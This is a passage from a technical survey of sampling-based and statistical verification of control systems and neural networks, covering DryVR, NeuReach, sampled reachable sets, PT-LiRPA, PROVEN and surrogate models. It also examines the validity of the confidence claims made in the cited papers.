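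The mistake invalidates Lin and Bansal's derivation of their final formula from conformal prediction, but not their numerical bounds. That formula is the same as the holdout formula, which is valid for a set fixed before sampling.

### Trying again until it works

Suppose an engineer trains a controller, tests it on fresh runs and, if it fails, trains another. Each test has a 5 per cent chance of passing a controller that doesn't meet the requirement. If the engineer makes up to five independent attempts and accepts any controller that passes, the chance of accepting a bad one can reach 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. If the engineer reports only the successful test, the stated confidence would still be 95 per cent.

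The union bound also fixes this. If each of the five tests has an error chance of 1 per cent, the chance that at least one of them errs is at most 5 per cent. For a coverage of 95 per cent, each test then needs 90 violation-free runs instead of 59. If the number of attempts isn't known in advance, the engineer can allow an error chance of 2.5 per cent for the first attempt and halve it for each later one, because the total never exceeds 5 per cent.

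When simulations are quick to run, the confidence for each candidate can be set so high that the total chance of error across many candidates is negligible. Lin and Bansal search for a large safe set by testing many candidates, each with a permitted error chance of 10⁻¹⁶. Even for a million candidates, listed in advance, the total would be only 10⁻¹⁰. Because their sample is large, with 731 violations, raising the confidence from 90 per cent to 1 − 10⁻¹⁶ reduces the lower bound on the safe share of the set only from 99.979 to about 99.973 per cent.

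### One run or the whole reachable set

A set that contains 95 per cent of future runs need not contain the reachable set. In the original one-neuron loop, with x uniform on [−1, 1], the interval [−1, 0.475] contains x⁺ on 97.5 per cent of runs, but it does not contain all of the reachable set, [−1, 0.5]. More samples would move the upper end closer to 0.5, but the largest sampled value would almost surely stay below 0.5.

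Some papers blur this difference. In their abstract, Hashemi and colleagues describe a set such that "any reachable state during deployment lies in this set" with a chosen probability. Their conformal argument supports a weaker claim, which covers only the states that one random run reaches. Dietrich and colleagues explicitly define the violation probability as the chance that one unseen run ends outside the set.

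The simplest repair is to state the claim for one run. A claim about many runs needs a smaller α. For one bound to hold on all of the next 100 runs with 95 per cent probability, the union bound requires α = 0.0005, and a finite conformal bound then needs at least 1,999 recorded runs. A claim about the whole reachable set needs information random runs can't provide, such as a proved limit on how fast neighbouring trajectories separate.

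### Stating a mixed claim

A mixed claim can usually fit into four sentences:

1. For one run of [length], with initial states and errors distributed as in [source of the runs], [the safety property] holds with probability at least [coverage].
2. The confidence is [level] over the draw of [number] calibration runs, after allowing for [number] attempts.
3. The analysis proves the property for every [initial state and error] that satisfies [the premise].
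4. The claim also assumes [the plant model, and any limit on how conditions may change].

For the loop with a sensor error, suppose an engineer records 199 independent runs and the 195th smallest error is 0.38. The claim becomes:

1. For one step, with x uniform on [−1, 1] and sensor errors distributed as in the recorded runs, x⁺ is at most 0.7 with probability at least 95 per cent.
2. The confidence is 97 per cent over the draw of 199 runs, with the rank chosen in advance and a single attempt.
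3. The analysis proves that x⁺ is at most 0.69 for every x in [−1, 1] and every error of at most 0.38.
4. The claim also assumes that the loop's equation is exact and that the sensor works under the same conditions as before.

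## Estimating sensitivity and reachable sets from samples alone

The claim about the loop with a sensor error depended on recorded errors, and an engineer may need a similar premise about the dynamics when the plant exists only as simulation code. To guarantee a tube, the engineer must prove a limit on how fast neighbouring trajectories separate, and that proof starts from the plant's equations. Without the equations, the engineer can only measure the separation in simulated runs and fit a limit to it. The tube then contains the reachable set only if the fitted limit also holds for runs nobody simulated.

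### Fitting a growth rate

*DRYVR* (Fan, Qi and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool that fits such a limit for cars and engines. DryVR needs a list of the system's modes, such as cruising and braking, and the time intervals in which the system may switch between them. The motion within each mode comes from a black-box simulator, a program that returns the states along a run without revealing its equations.

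DryVR assumes that the distance between two runs in the same mode grows at most exponentially, so

‖ξ(x, t) − ξ(x′, t)‖ ≤ K·e^(γt)·‖x − x′‖.

Dividing by the initial distance and taking logarithms gives

ln(distance at time t / initial distance) ≤ ln K + γt.

The right-hand side is a straight line in t. Each pair of simulated runs gives one point on a graph for every recorded time, and fitting the bound means finding a line that passes above all the points. For example, two runs that start 0.2 apart and are 0.3 apart after one second give a point at height ln 1.5, or 0.41. If the line 0.3 + 0.2t lies above every point, then K is 1.35 and γ is 0.2. For a ball of initial states with radius 0.1, the tube then has radius 0.37 after five seconds.

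Many lines lie above the points, so DryVR uses a linear program to find one that is low at the end of the run. It can also divide the run into shorter intervals and fit a separate rate to each. Dividing the run made the tube more precise for an engine model but made little difference in the driving examples.

### What the sample supports

Fan and colleagues state that k random points are enough if

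k ≥ (1/ε)·ln(1/δ).

With enough sampled points, the fitted line fails for less than a fraction ε of new points, with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = δ = 0.05, 60 points suffice.

The proof has a gap because it bounds the chance that the sample misses every violation of one fixed line, but the algorithm uses the sample to choose the line. For a convex fit with two parameters, the standard correction adds kε(1 − ε)^(k−1) to the bound on the chance of failure. With 60 points the corrected bound is 19 per cent, and reducing it to 5 per cent takes 93 points.

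The points also have to be independent, but DryVR compares every pair of runs at every recorded time. Twenty runs form 190 pairs, but at most ten of those pairs can be chosen without using a run twice. A line fitted to ten independent pairs has a much weaker guarantee, because at 95 per cent confidence up to 39 per cent of new pairs may violate it.

The fitted bounds did far better than this in tests. For dozens of modes, Fan and colleagues simulated 1,000 new runs and checked every pair at every time. With more than ten training runs, the bound held at 96 per cent of the points, and with more than 20 it held at over 99.9 per cent. These percentages are shares of points rather than runs, so a pair recorded at 1,000 times could break the bound once and still count as 99.9 per cent correct, although a single violation may be enough for a collision.

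### Where DryVR relies on the fit

To verify a manoeuvre, DryVR fits a bound for the first mode, simulates runs and widens them into a tube. It then uses the part of the tube in which a switch may occur as the initial set for the next mode. If the tube touches the unsafe set, DryVR splits the initial set or the switching intervals and tries again.

The widening step is guaranteed to be sound only if the fitted bound holds for every pair of states it is applied to, so a bound that holds for 99.9 per cent of points is not enough. For example, if three starting states are drawn at random from [−1, 1] for the one-neuron loop x⁺ = x − ReLU(x)/2, all three are positive one time in eight. The loop then halves the distance between each pair, so the fitted growth factor is 1/2. Widening the run from 0 with this factor gives [−0.5, 0.5], and DryVR would wrongly report that x⁺ never falls below −0.6.

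Each mode has its own fit, so a single "safe" verdict can depend on many fits. The overtaking example has 12 stages. If each fit has a 5 per cent chance of missing its target, the chance that at least one misses could be as high as 60 per cent, by the union bound.

In that example, one car moves left, passes another and moves back. With the rear car starting between −1 and 1 along the road and the front car between 14 and 16, DryVR reported that the cars never come too close, after four refinements and 208 seconds. With the front car starting between 4 and 6.5, it reported a violation after 152 seconds. DryVR also simulates random manoeuvres before it fits a bound, and if one of them is unsafe, the result doesn't depend on that bound.

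A later study by Fan and colleagues used DryVR to estimate how severe collisions could be. Two cars travel at 30 metres per second, 40 to 50 metres apart, and the front one brakes. The driver behind reacts after 0.7 to 2.4 seconds. The researchers divided these ranges into 170 cells and computed the worst collision speed in each. The highest of these was 17.5 metres per second, for a gap of 40 to 41 metres and a reaction time of 2.3 to 2.4 seconds. Weighting each cell by its estimated probability gave an average of 2.86 metres per second. This average is an upper limit on the expected collision speed if the fitted bounds hold, the estimated distributions are right, and the gap doesn't affect the reaction time.

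An engineer who doesn't trust the fit can still get a valid statistical claim by testing the final tube on fresh random runs, as in the holdout method.

### Training a network to predict the tube

DryVR has to fit and simulate again for each new initial set. Sun and Mitra (2022), in *NeuReach*, train one neural network for a whole family of initial sets. Its inputs are a description of the initial set and a time t, and its output is a matrix C. The predicted set is the ellipsoid of states x with

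‖C·(x − c)‖ ≤ 1,

where c is the state at time t on the run from the centre of the initial set. Training penalises simulated states outside the ellipsoid, and also penalises the ellipsoid's volume. For an eight-variable quadrotor, the trained network takes about 0.3 milliseconds per prediction.

NeuReach's guarantee concerns the probability that a state lies outside its predicted ellipsoid when the initial set, the starting state within it and the time are all random. For N independent training samples, Sun and Mitra prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−2Nε²), this error is at most

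training loss + (12/α)·L_g·√(p/N) + ε.

Here p is the number of network parameters, α is a setting of the loss function, and L_g limits how fast ‖C·(x − c)‖ can change with the parameters.

With the default settings of α = 0.001 and N = 100,000, this bound is too loose to be useful. The network has at least 4,096 weights, so the middle term is at least 2,400 times L_g. L_g is at least the distance from c to the farthest state, which is close to 0.5 early in the runs of a jet-engine benchmark. The theorem's upper bound on a probability is therefore about 1,000, far above 1. Reducing the middle term to 0.01 would take around 10¹⁵ samples. The training samples also aren't independent, because they come from 100 initial sets, with ten runs from each set and 100 time points from each run.

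The measured errors are much smaller. Sun and Mitra tested ten new initial sets per system, with 100 runs from each.

| System | NeuReach, states outside | NeuReach, volume | DryVR, states outside | DryVR, volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 0.1% | 17.9 | 0.3% | 38.3 |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 0.1% | 39.2 | 0.2% | 76.4 |
| Quadrotor | 1.9% | 374 | 2.1% | 1,025,146 |
| F-16, ball-shaped initial sets | 0.4% | 28,154 | 0.4% | 62,652 |
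| F-16, boxes | 2.5% | 31,466 | – | – |

The comparison probably favours NeuReach, because it reuses one DryVR fit for all initial sets, whereas DryVR normally makes a new one for each.

An error rate averaged over time steps can be low even when many runs leave the tube. The jet-engine runs have 200 time steps, so an error of 0.1 per cent could mean that 20 per cent of runs leave the tube once. For the F-16 with box-shaped initial sets, an average of 15 of the 600 states on each run fell outside. Sun and Mitra say that the predicted tube verifies that the aircraft doesn't crash, because the tube stays above the ground. That conclusion is sound only if the tube contains every run from the given initial set, but the theorem and the test both describe an average over many sets.

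### Random samples with a safety margin

A reachable set can also be estimated without fitting anything. In *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis*, Lew and Pavone (2020) simulate from random starts and take the convex hull of the final states. They prove that this hull converges to the convex hull of the reachable set as the number of samples grows, provided samples can land near every reachable state. With finitely many samples, however, the estimate lies inside the true hull, and if the reachable set is a disc, the estimate never contains all of it.

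Lew, Janson and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis*, fix this by enlarging the hull by a margin ε. They prove that the enlarged hull contains the whole reachable set with probability at least 1 − δ, where

δ = D·(1 − Λ)^M.

M is the number of samples and L is a Lipschitz constant of the map from initial to final states. D is the number of balls of radius ε/(2L) needed to cover the boundary of the initial set, and Λ is a lower bound on the probability that one sample lands within ε/(2L) of any given boundary state.

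With probability at least 1 − δ, every ball contains a sample. In that case, each boundary state is within ε/L of a sampled initial state, so its final state is within ε of a sampled final state, and the margin covers it.

Lew and colleagues applied this to the double integrator of Everett and colleagues, whose initial set is a square with sides of 0.5. With ε = 0.02 and L = 1, the balls have a radius of 0.01, and about 100 of them cover the square's boundary. A random point on the boundary has a 1 per cent chance of landing within 0.01 of any given boundary state. With 1,400 samples, δ is 100 × 0.99¹⁴⁰⁰, or about 0.00008.

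This claim is stronger than the coverage claims in the previous section because its probability is only over the draw of the samples. If the draw is good, the set contains the final state reached from every initial state, including one that an adversary picks. The sets were also tighter than those from Reach-LP, and the difference grew with the number of steps. But Reach-LP's guarantee needs no assumption about L.

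The engineer needs to know three things in advance:

- **A valid L.** If L were 10 in the example, the same guarantee would need about 16,100 samples, and with 1,400 the formula gives a δ far above 1. Estimating L from simulations isn't enough, for the same reason as with DeepNNC, and Lew and Pavone also warn that such estimates are not guaranteed upper bounds.
- **The sampling density near the boundary.** This is the easiest requirement, because the engineer chooses the distribution.
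- **That the boundary of the reachable set comes from the boundary of the initial set.** The function |x| on [−1, 1] violates this. Both ends map to 1, so samples from the boundary never reveal that 0 is reachable. The exact flow of a plant with a Lipschitz equation can't fold in this way, because its trajectories never meet, but a discrete-time loop with a neural controller can. The engineer then has to cover the interior as well, which takes many more samples.

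Adding the margin is therefore sound, at the stated confidence, only if L is large enough and the boundary condition holds.

### How many samples an accurate estimate needs

A large enough box contains the reachable set without any simulation, so the number of samples matters only if the estimate also has to be accurate. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026) measures accuracy by the Hausdorff distance, which is at most r if every reachable state is within r of the estimate and every state in the estimate is within r of a reachable one. This requirement is stricter than coverage, which allows an estimate to miss a distant part of the reachable set if few runs go there.

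Their July paper assumes that the plant's equation has a Lipschitz constant L and that the sampling density is nowhere too low. It also requires that a ball of some fixed size fits inside the initial set at every boundary point, which rules out boxes because of their corners. In October, Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, relaxed two of these assumptions. They allow corners and replace L by a one-sided constant μ, which, like the matrix measure, can be negative if trajectories contract. For n ≥ 2 state variables and sufficiently small r, any method that sees only the final states of independent random runs fails in some cases, with probability above δ, if it has fewer than

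(1/(2ρκ))·(e^(μT)·R/(2r))ⁿ·ln(1/(2δ))

samples. R is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the initial set, T is the horizon, and ρ is the lowest sampling density relative to uniform sampling. The July bound has the same form, with L in place of μ and without the factor 1/(ρκ).

The constant κ describes the initial set's shape. It is the smallest fraction of a small ball that can lie inside the set when the ball's centre is in the set. This fraction is close to 1/2 at a smooth edge, 1/4 at the corner of a square, and 1/24 at a 15-degree corner. Few random samples land in a sharp corner, so the method needs more samples when the set has one.

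The sample counts in the table come from the October formula with uniform sampling, r equal to 1 per cent of R, 95 per cent confidence and κ = 1/2ⁿ, the value for a box. They are worst cases over all initial sets whose corners are no sharper than a box's, so a particular box may need fewer samples.

| State variables | Distances shrink by a factor of e | Distances stay the same | Distances grow by a factor of e |
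|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,600 | 11,500 | 85,000 |
| 6 | 2.9 billion | 1.2 trillion | 460 trillion |

Liu and colleagues also prove an upper bound, a number of samples that is always enough to get within r of every reachable state. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this number is 2·4ⁿ times the lower bound, or 32 times for two variables and 8,192 times for six. Both bounds depend on r, μ, T, ρ and κ in the same way.

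In the experiments, error growth tracked μ rather than the Lipschitz constant L. Three rotating systems all had an L of about 4, which would allow the error to grow more than 3,000-fold over two seconds. But with μ at 0.5, 0 and −1, the error changed by factors of 2.74, 1.00 and 0.13, almost exactly e^(2μ).

If the initial set has separate pieces, contraction reduces the number of samples needed only up to a point. For nine small squares in a strongly contracting system, the number fell from about 30,000 to around 100 and then levelled off at 45. By then one sample could represent a whole square, but every square still had to receive one.

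### Methods that use more than final states

The lower bound does not apply to methods that know both the initial set and the plant's equations. The October proof compares two initial sets that are identical except near one sharp tip, under the same dynamics, which only scale the state. If no sample comes from that tip, one can't tell from the final states which set is the right one. An engineer who knew the initial set and the equations could compute the exact reachable set by scaling the initial set, without simulating anything.

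Bound propagation, derived discrepancy functions and polynomial fits with a proved error all use this knowledge, so these results don't apply to them. They can still need exponentially many cells or simulations, as the earlier grid counts showed, but for different reasons. The bound's assumptions don't hold for DryVR either, because it has access to each run's starting state, though this doesn't make its fitted growth rate any more reliable.

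The bound also doesn't cover adaptive sampling, because its samples aren't independent. Liu and colleagues tested a method adapted from Lew and Pavone that moves half of the starting points in directions expected to extend the hull. On simulated robot arms with 3,000 samples, it reduced the error by 59 per cent for four state variables, 21 per cent for six and 13 per cent for eight. With uniform sampling, the fitted trends imply that halving the error takes 8 times as many samples for four variables and 25 times as many for eight. With adaptive sampling, it takes about 5 and 19 times as many.

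## Replacing guaranteed neuron ranges with sampled ones

An engineer who has a network's weights can bound its outputs without any samples, but for a large network the bounds may be too loose to prove anything. Much of the looseness comes from the range [l, u] of each neuron's input, which determines the lines that bound propagation puts around its ReLU. Deep in a network, the guaranteed ranges can be far wider than the true ones. PT-LiRPA, the method of Marzari and colleagues, estimates the ranges from samples and leaves the rest of the calculation unchanged:

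1. Draw inputs uniformly at random from the input box.
2. Run the network on them and record the smallest and largest value that reaches each neuron.
3. Use these two values, with or without a safety margin, as l and u for the neuron's lines.
4. Propagate the lines back to the inputs and minimise the resulting linear function over the whole box.

Unlike DualApp, PT-LiRPA doesn't check the lines on guaranteed ranges.

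Marzari and colleagues illustrate the gain on a network with two inputs and four hidden neurons, whose outputs lie between −33 and 18.9. Interval arithmetic bounds the outputs by [−56, 32], and CROWN bounds them by [−42, 24.3]. When CROWN uses neuron ranges estimated from 10,000 samples with no margin, its bounds tighten to [−34.4, 24.2]. Most of the improvement comes from one neuron, whose guaranteed range extends to 28 although its input never exceeds 22.

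### An upper line that passes below the function

In the one-neuron loop x⁺ = x − ReLU(x)/2, the neuron's input ranges over [−1, 1]. Suppose the sampled values run only from −0.9 to 0.96. The upper line is then

0.96(z + 0.9)/1.86.

The upper line lies below the ReLU at z = 1 (about 0.981 instead of 1) and at z = −1 (−0.052 instead of 0). The lower bound on x⁺ uses this line, and the error at z = −1 leads to a bound of −0.974, although a run of the loop from −1 stays at −1. A verifier would therefore wrongly accept the requirement that x⁺ never falls below −0.98.

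The lower line remains valid outside the sampled range, because αz ≤ ReLU(z) for every z when α is between 0 and 1. If an input exceeds the sampled maximum u by e, the upper line is too low by e·|l|/(u + |l|), which is less than e. Later layers can multiply this error by large weights, but slack in other neurons' lines may offset it, so a wrong range doesn't always make the final bound wrong.

### A guarantee for most inputs

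Marzari and colleagues first prove a guarantee that allows some exceptions. For a single neuron, it follows from Wilks's tolerance limits. According to their lemma, the range of the neuron's values over n sampled inputs contains its value for at least a fraction R of all inputs, with probability 1 − Rⁿ. Covering 99 per cent of inputs with 99 per cent confidence therefore takes 459 samples.

That formula is correct for one end of the range, but the ReLU example shows that both ends matter. The probability for a two-sided range is

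1 − nRⁿ⁻¹ + (n − 1)Rⁿ,

which requires 662 samples. With 459, the confidence is only 94.4 per cent.

For a network with m neurons, the paper divides the permitted share of exceptions equally among the neurons and asks for a confidence of ψ^(1/m) in each range, where ψ is the overall confidence. Each neuron then needs

n ≥ ln(1 − ψ^(1/m)) / ln(1 − (1 − R)/m)

samples. With 1,000 neurons and both levels at 99 per cent, this is about 1.15 million samples per neuron, or 1.42 million with the two-sided formula. The proof assumes a separate sample for each neuron, which would mean more than a billion inputs in total. The published algorithm instead uses one sample for all neurons. The union bound justifies this with almost exactly the same 1.15 million inputs, so the separate samples are unnecessary.

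The experiments used between 10,000 and 350,000 samples. For the small example network, the paper describes 10,000 samples as enough to cover 99.9 per cent of inputs with 99 per cent confidence. By the paper's own formula, its four neurons require about 24,000 samples, and 10,000 give a confidence of 71 per cent. For 1,000 neurons, 350,000 samples are enough to cover 96.7 per cent of inputs. One of the competition networks tested has 45,000 neurons and would need 69 million samples. With 350,000 samples, the formula gives no guarantee for that network at 99 per cent confidence.

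Random sampling can support a claim about most inputs without neuron ranges. If the network classifies all 350,000 sampled inputs correctly, we can be 99 per cent confident that it classifies at least 99.998 per cent of the box correctly, however many neurons it has. Sampled ranges are therefore useful only if they support a claim about the inputs that random sampling would miss.

### Extending the guarantee to every input

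To cover every input, Marzari and colleagues estimate how far the sampled extremes are from the true ones and widen each range by that amount.

Their first estimate assumes that the neuron's value has a Lipschitz constant L. A sample within Δ/L of the input with the smallest value is then enough to find that value to within Δ. For d inputs, the theorem states that this happens with probability at least

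1 − exp(−n·c·(Δ/L)ᵈ),

where c is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. The formula treats the volume of the small ball around the minimum as a probability. This is right only if the input set has volume 1 and contains the whole ball. For a neuron that receives x from [−1, 1], neither condition holds. With 100 samples and Δ = 0.02, the formula gives 98.2 per cent, but the true probability is 63.4 per cent. The paper mentions that the edge of the set may cut off part of the ball, but the formula doesn't allow for it.

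Because this bound is very loose when there are many inputs, the method uses a second one, from extreme-value theory, which describes the largest and smallest values in large random samples. If Y₁ and Y₂ are the two smallest sampled values, the method lowers Y₁ by

(Y₂ − Y₁) / ((1 − p)^(−a) − 1),

where p is the permitted chance of error. The number a describes how rare values near the minimum are, and the method estimates it from the same sample. A similar correction raises the maximum.

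The exponent appears to be inverted and, given how the paper defines a, should be −1/a. For example, a neuron that adds two inputs, each uniform on [0, 1], has its minimum of 0 at a corner of the input square, and a is 2. With p = 0.01 and a large sample, the printed correction reaches 0 in only 96.1 per cent of cases, not 99. For a neuron that adds ten such inputs, a is 10 and the correction reaches 0 in only 36.6 per cent of cases.

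The theory also describes a limit as the sample grows and requires the function to be smooth. For ReLU networks, the paper proposes splitting the input set until every ReLU is linear and then sampling each piece. But the whole network is linear on each piece, so a linear program can find the exact extremes without sampling.

The number of inputs strongly affects how close a finite sample gets to the extremes. The table is for a first-layer neuron that weights every input equally, so it reaches its extremes at two opposite corners of the box.

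| Inputs | Share of the true range that 350,000 samples typically cover |
|---|---|
| 2 | 99.8% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 16 | 62% |
| 784 | 10% |

The last row corresponds to an MNIST image, for which the correction would have to supply the missing 90 per cent from a sample with no input near either corner. Interval arithmetic gives the exact range for first-layer neurons, so sampling is unnecessary there, but no such shortcut exists for deeper layers. Even in the small example network, which has only two inputs, two of the four corrected ranges end too early, at 6.99 instead of 7 and at 19.92 instead of 20.

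### Confidence in one range and in all of them

Each range has two ends, so by the union bound all m ranges are correct with probability at least 1 − 2mp. For 1,024 neurons and 99 per cent confidence, p can be at most 0.0000049. The correction grows almost in proportion to 1/p. In a test on a two-layer network with 1,024 neurons per layer, the average correction at p = 0.01 was 8.8 per cent of a neuron's smallest sampled value. At p = 0.0000049 it would be about 180 times that value, which would make the bounds useless.

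Marzari and colleagues measured this effect on the same network. Their bounds were tighter than those of α-CROWN, the version of CROWN that optimises the slopes α, only when the confidence per neuron was 99.5 per cent or lower. At 99.5 per cent, 1 − 2mp is about −9, so the union bound gives no guarantee for the whole network. They report that their main comparisons used settings with 1 − 2mp of at least 0.99. This is hard to reconcile with their measurement, because those settings should have produced very loose bounds.

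The results were nevertheless good in the one case the researchers could check exactly. For one image, at 99 per cent confidence per neuron, PT-LiRPA's ranges contained the exact ranges of all ten outputs and were narrower than α-CROWN's. The first output, for example, lies between −17.26 and −15.49. PT-LiRPA gave [−17.44, −15.38] and α-CROWN gave [−17.77, −15.20].

### Sound lines with random inputs

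The earlier *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) keeps the guaranteed ranges but assumes that the input noise follows a known distribution. Bound propagation gives a linear function that lies below the network's safety margin for every input in the box. Whenever this function is positive, the margin is too, so the probability that the function is positive is a lower bound on the probability that the margin is positive. The lower bound is much easier to compute than the margin's own probability, because the distribution of a linear function of the noise can be readily calculated or bounded.

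In the one-neuron loop, linear bounds with α = 0 show that x⁺ ≤ x for every x in [−1, 1]. If x is uniform on [−1, 1], this proves that x⁺ ≤ 0.7 in at least 85 per cent of runs. In fact x⁺ ≤ 0.7 in every run, but the bound is too loose to prove it for the other 15 per cent.

The method of Weng and colleagues needs no samples, so its result doesn't depend on which samples are drawn. If the noise doesn't follow the assumed distribution, the stated probability may be wrong, but the linear bound still holds throughout the box. When they accepted a failure probability of 0.01 per cent, the certified perturbation grew, relative to the worst-case bound, by up to 78.9 per cent on small networks and 32.8 per cent on large ones.

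### Results on classifiers

Marzari and colleagues compared the average certified perturbation on ten images per network. Besides CROWN and PROVEN, they tested randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. The three probabilistic methods had a nominal confidence of 99 per cent.

| Network | CROWN | PROVEN | Randomized smoothing | PT-LiRPA |
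|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers, ReLU | 0.0357 | 0.0556 | 0.0461 | 0.0558 |
| MNIST, 3 layers, ReLU | 0.0311 | 0.0352 | 0.0345 | 0.0665 |
| MNIST, 2 layers, tanh | 0.0183 | 0.0292 | 0.0230 | 0.0295 |
| MNIST, 3 layers, tanh | 0.0124 | 0.0136 | 0.0129 | 0.0257 |
| MNIST, 4 layers, sigmoid | 0.0198 | 0.0217 | 0.0244 | 0.0551 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers, ReLU | 0.0024 | 0.0026 | 0.0078 | 0.0087 |
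| CIFAR-10, 7 layers, ReLU | 0.0020 | 0.0021 | 0.0063 | 0.0047 |

PT-LiRPA's values are up to 3.62 times CROWN's, 3.31 times PROVEN's and 2.26 times those of randomized smoothing, which did better on the last network. PT-LiRPA's values are also 1.4 to 1.9 times those of newer worst-case methods. The PROVEN values come from its own paper because its code was unavailable.

These numbers measure different things. PROVEN's 99 per cent is a share of noisy inputs, and randomized smoothing certifies the majority vote, not the original network. PT-LiRPA's 99 per cent is meant to be the chance that the sample gave valid ranges for every input, but the union bound supports that only if p was as small as stated.

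The reported sampling time also looks too low. The paper reports 0.004 seconds for each set of ranges on the five-layer CIFAR-10 network. Running 350,000 inputs through that network takes more than ten trillion arithmetic operations, or about 0.3 seconds at the graphics card's normal rated speed. Certification with PT-LiRPA computed the ranges 120 times and took 56 seconds longer than with CROWN alone, which is nearly half a second extra for each set of ranges. Sampling probably accounts for much of this extra time, though the paper attributes it to the larger perturbations.

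In a second test, the researchers built their ranges into α,β-CROWN and ran it on problems from the 2022 and 2023 verification competitions.

| Benchmark | Problems | Undecided, guaranteed ranges | Undecided, sampled ranges | Seconds, guaranteed | Seconds, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 45 | 0 | 0 | 26 | 16 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 32 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 92 |
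| CIFAR-10 with uneven brightness | 72 | 2 | 0 | 1,554 | 409 |
| TinyImageNet | 24 | 6 | 0 | 1,430 | 426 |

With sampled ranges, the tool reported that all eight problems the sound version left undecided were safe. The sound version found no proof to check these answers against. The two versions agreed on every other problem, including 24 violated ones, but this is weak evidence that the sampled ranges are valid. Both versions attack the network first, and a successful attack settles the problem before the ranges matter.

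The algorithm can also report a violation without a witness when the upper bound on the margin is negative throughout part of the box. That bound may be wrong if the ranges are sampled, but running the network on any input from that part would check it.

Marzari and colleagues present the method as a complement to formal proof. They argue that a formal verifier does not distinguish one misclassified input from a large unsafe region, gives the engineer little information about perturbations beyond the certified size, and often runs out of time on large networks. These are real limitations, and "probably safe" may be more useful than a timeout, but the stated 99 per cent does not reliably measure that probability. Sampled ranges could also show whether a proof is worth pursuing. If the bounds remain inconclusive even with ranges that are too narrow, tighter guaranteed ranges are unlikely to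 help, and the engineer should split the problem instead.

### What a control loop would add

Each of these tests involves a single pass through a network. Even the collision-avoidance networks, which are controllers, were tested without a plant. To use sampled ranges for a closed loop, an engineer could chain repeated copies of the controller and plant into one function and sample its initial states.

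Joining the control steps into one function increases the number of ranges. The controller in the car-following test of Xiang and colleagues has 40 neurons and reads its sensors 25 times in five seconds, so the joined function contains 1,000 neurons. For these neurons alone, a claim about 99 per cent of initial states would take 1.15 million simulated runs, and the nonlinear operations in the plant need ranges too.

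If the engineer samples uniformly from the box computed at each step, the fraction R refers to that box instead of to the runs, and the two can differ greatly. After ten steps of the one-neuron loop, interval arithmetic gives the box [−6, 1]. Half of all runs from uniformly random starts are then between 0 and 0.001, about 0.014 per cent of the box. Ranges that hold for 99 per cent of the box could fail for all of these runs. Sampling initial states and simulating the whole loop avoids this problem.

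Disturbances make the extremes harder to find because each step adds new random inputs. Suppose a gust shifts a vehicle by up to one unit in either direction at each of 25 steps. In the worst case, every gust blows the same way at full strength and the total shift is 25. In 350,000 runs with independent uniform gusts, the largest shift is typically about half that.

During branch and bound, PT-LiRPA draws fresh samples for every part of the input set, but its stated confidence, 1 − 2mp, accounts for only one set of ranges. With 1,000 neurons and 1,000 parts, an overall confidence of 99 per cent requires p to be at most 5 in a billion. Reusing the ranges from the whole set would avoid the extra chances of error if those ranges held for every input, but it would lose the benefit of smaller parts. Ranges that hold for only 99 per cent of the set could fail on every input in a part that makes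 up 1 per cent of it.

Splitting on neurons also makes sampling slow, because the algorithm draws inputs from the whole box and discards those outside the current part. After 20 splits that each halve the set, the algorithm keeps only about one input in a million, so collecting 350,000 samples for a single part would take about 370 billion draws.

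## Verifying a learned substitute and bounding its error from samples

Sampled neuron ranges still require an analysis of the whole network. That is impractical for a controller with thousands of image inputs, and impossible for a plant that exists only as simulation code. An engineer can instead verify a simpler surrogate and estimate how far the original departs from it:

1. Fit the surrogate to one set of simulated runs.
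2. Compute the surrogate's reachable set with a sound tool.
3. Simulate fresh runs of the original system and rank the surrogate's errors on them to get an error bound.
4. Enlarge the reachable set by that bound and check the result for safety.

The second step is a proof that covers every initial state, but the third is statistical. Together they show that one random run of the original stays in the enlarged set with probability at least 1 − α. The safety claim depends on the error bound, but a surrogate used only to search for violations doesn't need one.

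In the one-neuron loop x⁺ = x − ReLU(x)/2 on [−1, 1], the line x/4 + 1/8 can replace the controller ReLU(x)/2. The surrogate's next state is then 3x/4 − 1/8, which ranges over [−0.875, 0.625]. Its error is at most 0.125, which it reaches at x = −1, 0 and 1. If x is uniform on [−1, 1], fresh runs might give a 95 per cent error bound of 0.119. Extending the surrogate's range by 0.119 at each end gives [−0.994, 0.744]. This set contains x⁺ on about 99.7 per cent of runs, because most errors above 0.119 still leave x⁺ well inside it.

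### Predicting the safety margin

A surrogate for a single requirement can have just one output. In *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020) predict a run's safety margin from its parameters, such as the initial speed and angle. They fit a regression model to half of the simulated runs and use the other half to find an error bound d. If the predictions range from m to M over the whole parameter region, the margin of a random run lies in [m − d, M + d] with probability at least 1 − α. If m − d is positive, the run is safe with at least that probability.

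The value of m has to be a guaranteed lower bound, which an ordinary optimiser can't provide. Fan and colleagues therefore suggest global optimisers, SMT solvers or range analysis for neural networks.

When an interval contains zero, the algorithm splits the region and repeats the procedure on each part with new simulations. The surrogate's inputs are the uncertain parameters, so the number of state variables hardly matters. One test used a model of an F-16 fighter with 13 state variables, in which only two initial angles were uncertain. For the pull-up manoeuvre, the algorithm labelled 43.5 per cent of the region safe and 56.1 per cent unsafe, and left 0.4 per cent undecided.

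A poor fit makes d larger but doesn't lower the stated probability. A finite bound at 95 per cent needs at least 19 calibration runs, or 38 runs in total with an equal split. With fewer, the interval is infinite, so Fan and colleagues' conclusion that the method can provide the required probability with any number of samples holds only if infinite intervals are allowed. Their tests on a simulator of blood glucose in diabetes used ten runs per region, which leaves five for calibration. For a patient who eats five meals a day, they reported the whole region safe at the 95 per cent level, but direct simulation found 6.6 per cent of it unsafe.

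The algorithm tests smaller and smaller regions until one passes, so even with enough runs, the stated 95 per cent needs a correction for repeated attempts.

### Predicting a whole trajectory

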